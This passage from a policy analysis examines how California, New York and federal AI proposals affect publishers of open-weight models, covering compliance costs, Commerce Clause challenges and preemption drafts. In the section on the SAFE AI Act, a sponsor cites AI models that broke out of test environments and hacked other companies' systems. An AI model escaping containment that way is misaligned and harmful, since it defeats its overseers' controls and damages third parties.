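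This is a reasonable account of developers' incentives, but Engine wrote it before either law took effect, and New York has since replaced the text Engine criticised. Engine also got some details wrong. It wrote that SB 53 would make developers share their safety plans every three months, but the law requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and only from large developers. It also attributed the SB 1047 veto to concerns about startups and open-source models, but Newsom's veto message gives neither as a reason.

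Lobbyists face few consequences when their forecasts are wrong, and a warning that persuades legislators to change a law can become impossible to test. Slater reports that open-source organisations, developers and users warned that California's age-signal law could make it impossible for small projects to keep serving users in the state. Legislators then exempted those projects before the duty took effect, so nobody will learn whether they would have stopped serving Californians.

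A prediction that identifies a clause and a step the publisher can't perform is more useful to a committee than a general warning that a bill will stifle innovation.

### Open releases in 2026

Companies have continued to publish large open-weight models. Kimi K3 appeared in July. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1, according to The Rundown AI.

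These releases are better evidence about AB 2013 than about SB 53. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it probably required a training-data summary for each model that Californians could use, and the companies still published the models. If Large 4 has the same proportions as the trillion-parameter example used for thresholds, its training took far too little computation for SB 53 to apply. Releases by large companies also can't show how SB 1000 has affected volunteers who make image models.

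Even a clear fall in open releases this year would have several possible explanations. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July. A company that held a model back that month may have been more worried about federal restrictions than about California's laws.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI and proposes a legal safe harbor to protect open weights. State laws probably don't explain China's lead, because SB 53 and AB 2013 apply equally to Chinese and American developers that offer a covered model to Californians. Companies with no American assets do have some advantage, since California would find it harder to collect a penalty from them.

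The 2026 releases don't show whether a smaller publisher has withheld a model or blocked access from California because of these laws, what the hubs will do in January, or whether any authority has acted against an open publisher. Anyone who plans to tell a committee that there are no such cases should search for them first.

Enforcement records will take some work to search. WilmerHale notes that nearly all the AI and privacy bills it reviewed from California's 2026 session leave enforcement to the Attorney General or state agencies. Under SB 1000, city attorneys and county counsels can also sue, so a search may have to cover local offices across California's 58 counties. An investigation may also stay private for months before a case reaches court.

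How officials interpret a law can matter as much as how many cases they bring. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. A short official note on when someone "discovers" an incident could remove more doubt for publishers of open models than the first lawsuit.

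### Cost estimates and what they measure

The cost figures that opponents of state AI laws cite mostly concern other kinds of regulation.

- **California's rules on automated decisions.** The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated that these rules would cost startups tens of thousands of dollars at first and further sums later, according to Engine. The agency is a public body that was estimating the cost of its own rules, and economists criticised its figures as too low. The rules apply to companies that use AI to replace human decisions in areas such as lending and hiring, not to people who publish weights.
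- **AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions.** A legislative fiscal summary warned of costs that could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year for local government agencies. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, cite this figure against state AI laws, but it measures what public agencies might spend, and the bill has not become law.
- **Europe's privacy law.** Perault and Ramaswamy also cite a study which found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after the law, compared with less than 5 percent for large companies. The study concerns data protection, and its method would miss the volunteer behind release A, who has no profits to lose.

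The European study does support the more general point that a fixed cost weighs more on a small organisation. Suppose complying with AB 2013 costs $20,000 in legal advice and staff time. That adds about 0.007 percent to the $278 million spent on computation to train release D, and 20 percent to the $100,000 spent on computation for release B, the university's model. The volunteer, who may have spent $50, would either do the compliance work herself or take the model down.

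A study of open releases should therefore record hours worked as well as money spent, and include people who decided not to publish. It should also separate new work from work the publisher already did, such as writing a model card.

### The Commerce Clause argument

Perault and Ramaswamy wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, which also opposed SB 1047. They argue that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination, and leave the national market for models to Congress. A state that goes further, in their view, may breach the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have drawn three limits from it:

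- A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states.
- It may not burden interstate trade in a way that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. Lawyers call this the *Pike* test, after a 1970 case.
- It may not regulate commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. Some commentators now treat this as part of the *Pike* test.

Few AI bills openly favour local companies, so the argument depends on the other two limits.

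The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court stressed that farmers could change all their farms, separate the pigs meant for California, or stop selling there. They could also pass at least some of the cost on to customers.

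The strongest part of the argument is that an open publisher has fewer choices. If it released a special version for California or blocked downloads there, people could still copy the weights across the state line, and it cannot raise the price of a free download. Perault and Ramaswamy add that a developer could face liability in New York even after forbidding people to use its model there. A licence with such a ban would also not count as open source.

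They compare this with a 2025 decision on insulin by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Minnesota had regulated the price that manufacturers charged wholesalers whenever a Minnesotan eventually bought the drug. The court struck the law down because it controlled sales in other states. Similarly, a Seattle company that publishes a model and never deals with anyone in New York might have duties there because a stranger ran a copy. The decision does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits.

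The essay exaggerates when it says that current state proposals would compel "every open source AI model developer" to comply. The RAISE Act, one of its main examples, placed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation. Since then, New York has amended that act, and Colorado has rewritten its 2024 law, another of the essay's examples.

The argument fits California's AB 2013 and AI Transparency Act better, since both can apply to a volunteer in Ohio with a dozen users. But she has made her model available to Californians, so the regulated conduct is not wholly outside the state. She could strengthen her case by showing that the label on her pictures is easy to remove, since that reduces the local benefit a court would weigh against the burden on her.

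### How defenders of state law answer

*Ross* also provides a good answer, because the Court refused to treat compliance costs alone as an unconstitutional burden, even though the four justices who disagreed pointed to a 9.2 percent price increase. For release D, writing SB 53's framework and reports would cost a tiny fraction of what training did. The company can publish the same documents for every state and doesn't need a separate version of the model for California.

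The laws' benefits count too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A court is more likely to accept a requirement to disclose safety practices than one that dictates how an out-of-state company trains its models.

Other defenders make a political argument. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter asking Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states add to it (ARI, 2026). The signatories, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards and wrote that voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow. The letter does not discuss open-weight models, and the signatories' concern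 about the most advanced systems gives little reason to regulate the volunteer.

A state can reduce its legal risk without giving up its law. For example, SB 1000 could limit penalties for out-of-state volunteers to those who keep offering a model to Californians after the state notifies them. Volunteers could then choose whether to continue, and California could show that it was regulating their dealings with its residents.

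### Federal proposals to override state laws

Congress can remove much of the constitutional doubt by overriding (preempting) state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June.

A temporary override would help a volunteer less than a company that trains a new model every year, because the volunteer's model can stay online indefinitely. If she published an image model in the second year of the override and California's labelling law took effect again in the fourth, she would have to label a model she might no longer maintain.

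Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar negotiated a proposal that would have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says the proposal would also have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of unsafe models, and companies could have challenged that decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected a difficult path for the bill but considered it the most likely way to get action this year.

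The breadth of the override would matter most to open publishers. If it covered only state laws on catastrophic risk, it would replace SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Those laws don't apply to small models, so the volunteer and the university would gain nothing. An override of every state law on AI would free them from AB 2013 and the labelling duty, but it could also remove state laws against nudification apps unless Congress made an exception.

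President Trump has tried to restrain the states by executive order, without Congress. Rep. Don Beyer's office, presenting a bill to repeal the order, describes it as designed to stop state AI policies (*Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation to Repeal White House*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so publishers still have to follow the state laws.

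### The SAFE AI Act draft

By December, the main House proposals had moved away from overriding state law. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a draft of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test advanced models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. The Commerce Department's AI centre could limit how fast a company's models improve.

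*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the sponsors' case for the bill. Jacobs argued that no industry should police itself and pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. She called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it would give companies clear rules and an outside check on their work, while leaving Utah and other states free to add safeguards.

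The draft could restrict open weights more than any of the state laws does. An emergency order cannot recall published weights, so a regulator has good reason to block the open release of a model it would allow as an online service. For a borderline model, the outcome would depend on whether the evaluators also counted the benefits of open access.

Supporters of open weights have objected to milder ideas. When Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for capable models in July, Masnick accused the company in a headline of wanting "to ban everything that makes them good". That overstates the proposal, since a developer could still publish any model that passed. But a company would have to decide whether to train an open model without knowing whether it could release the result.

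The other difficulty is strict liability, which makes a person pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that it could curtail open-source development. Whether the SAFE draft would have this effect depends on whether it makes developers liable for other people's copies of their models. If it did, the developer of release D would have to pay for harm caused by copies that earn it nothing. The draft could limit liability for those copies to dangers that proper testing before release would have revealed.

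Two other bills address similar issues. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

A rule that requires approval before publication also raises a free-speech question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Sensible protections would include a short deadline for the government's decision and quick court review. Both would also help a publisher whose model loses value during the wait.

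| Proposal | State laws | Release A: volunteer's image model | Release D: large company's frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks, September | Overrides them, to an extent not yet public | Relief only if the override includes labelling and training data | Duty of care; the government could block release |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger ones in place | State duties continue | Would need approval before release |
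| Revised FRONTIER Act | Leaves stronger ones in place | State duties continue | Independent checks; the government could block release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Leaves stronger ones in place | State duties continue | Government testing, binding standards and liability; the government could block release |

The entries for release D assume that each proposal covers it as an advanced model. Under the three bills, its developer would have federal duties on top of those in California, New York and Illinois. A common standard would reduce those duties only if the states chose to repeal or align their own laws.

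Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE draft's measures would begin after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. State legislatures will hold at least one more regular session before then, so they can't rely on Congress to correct a badly drafted state bill.
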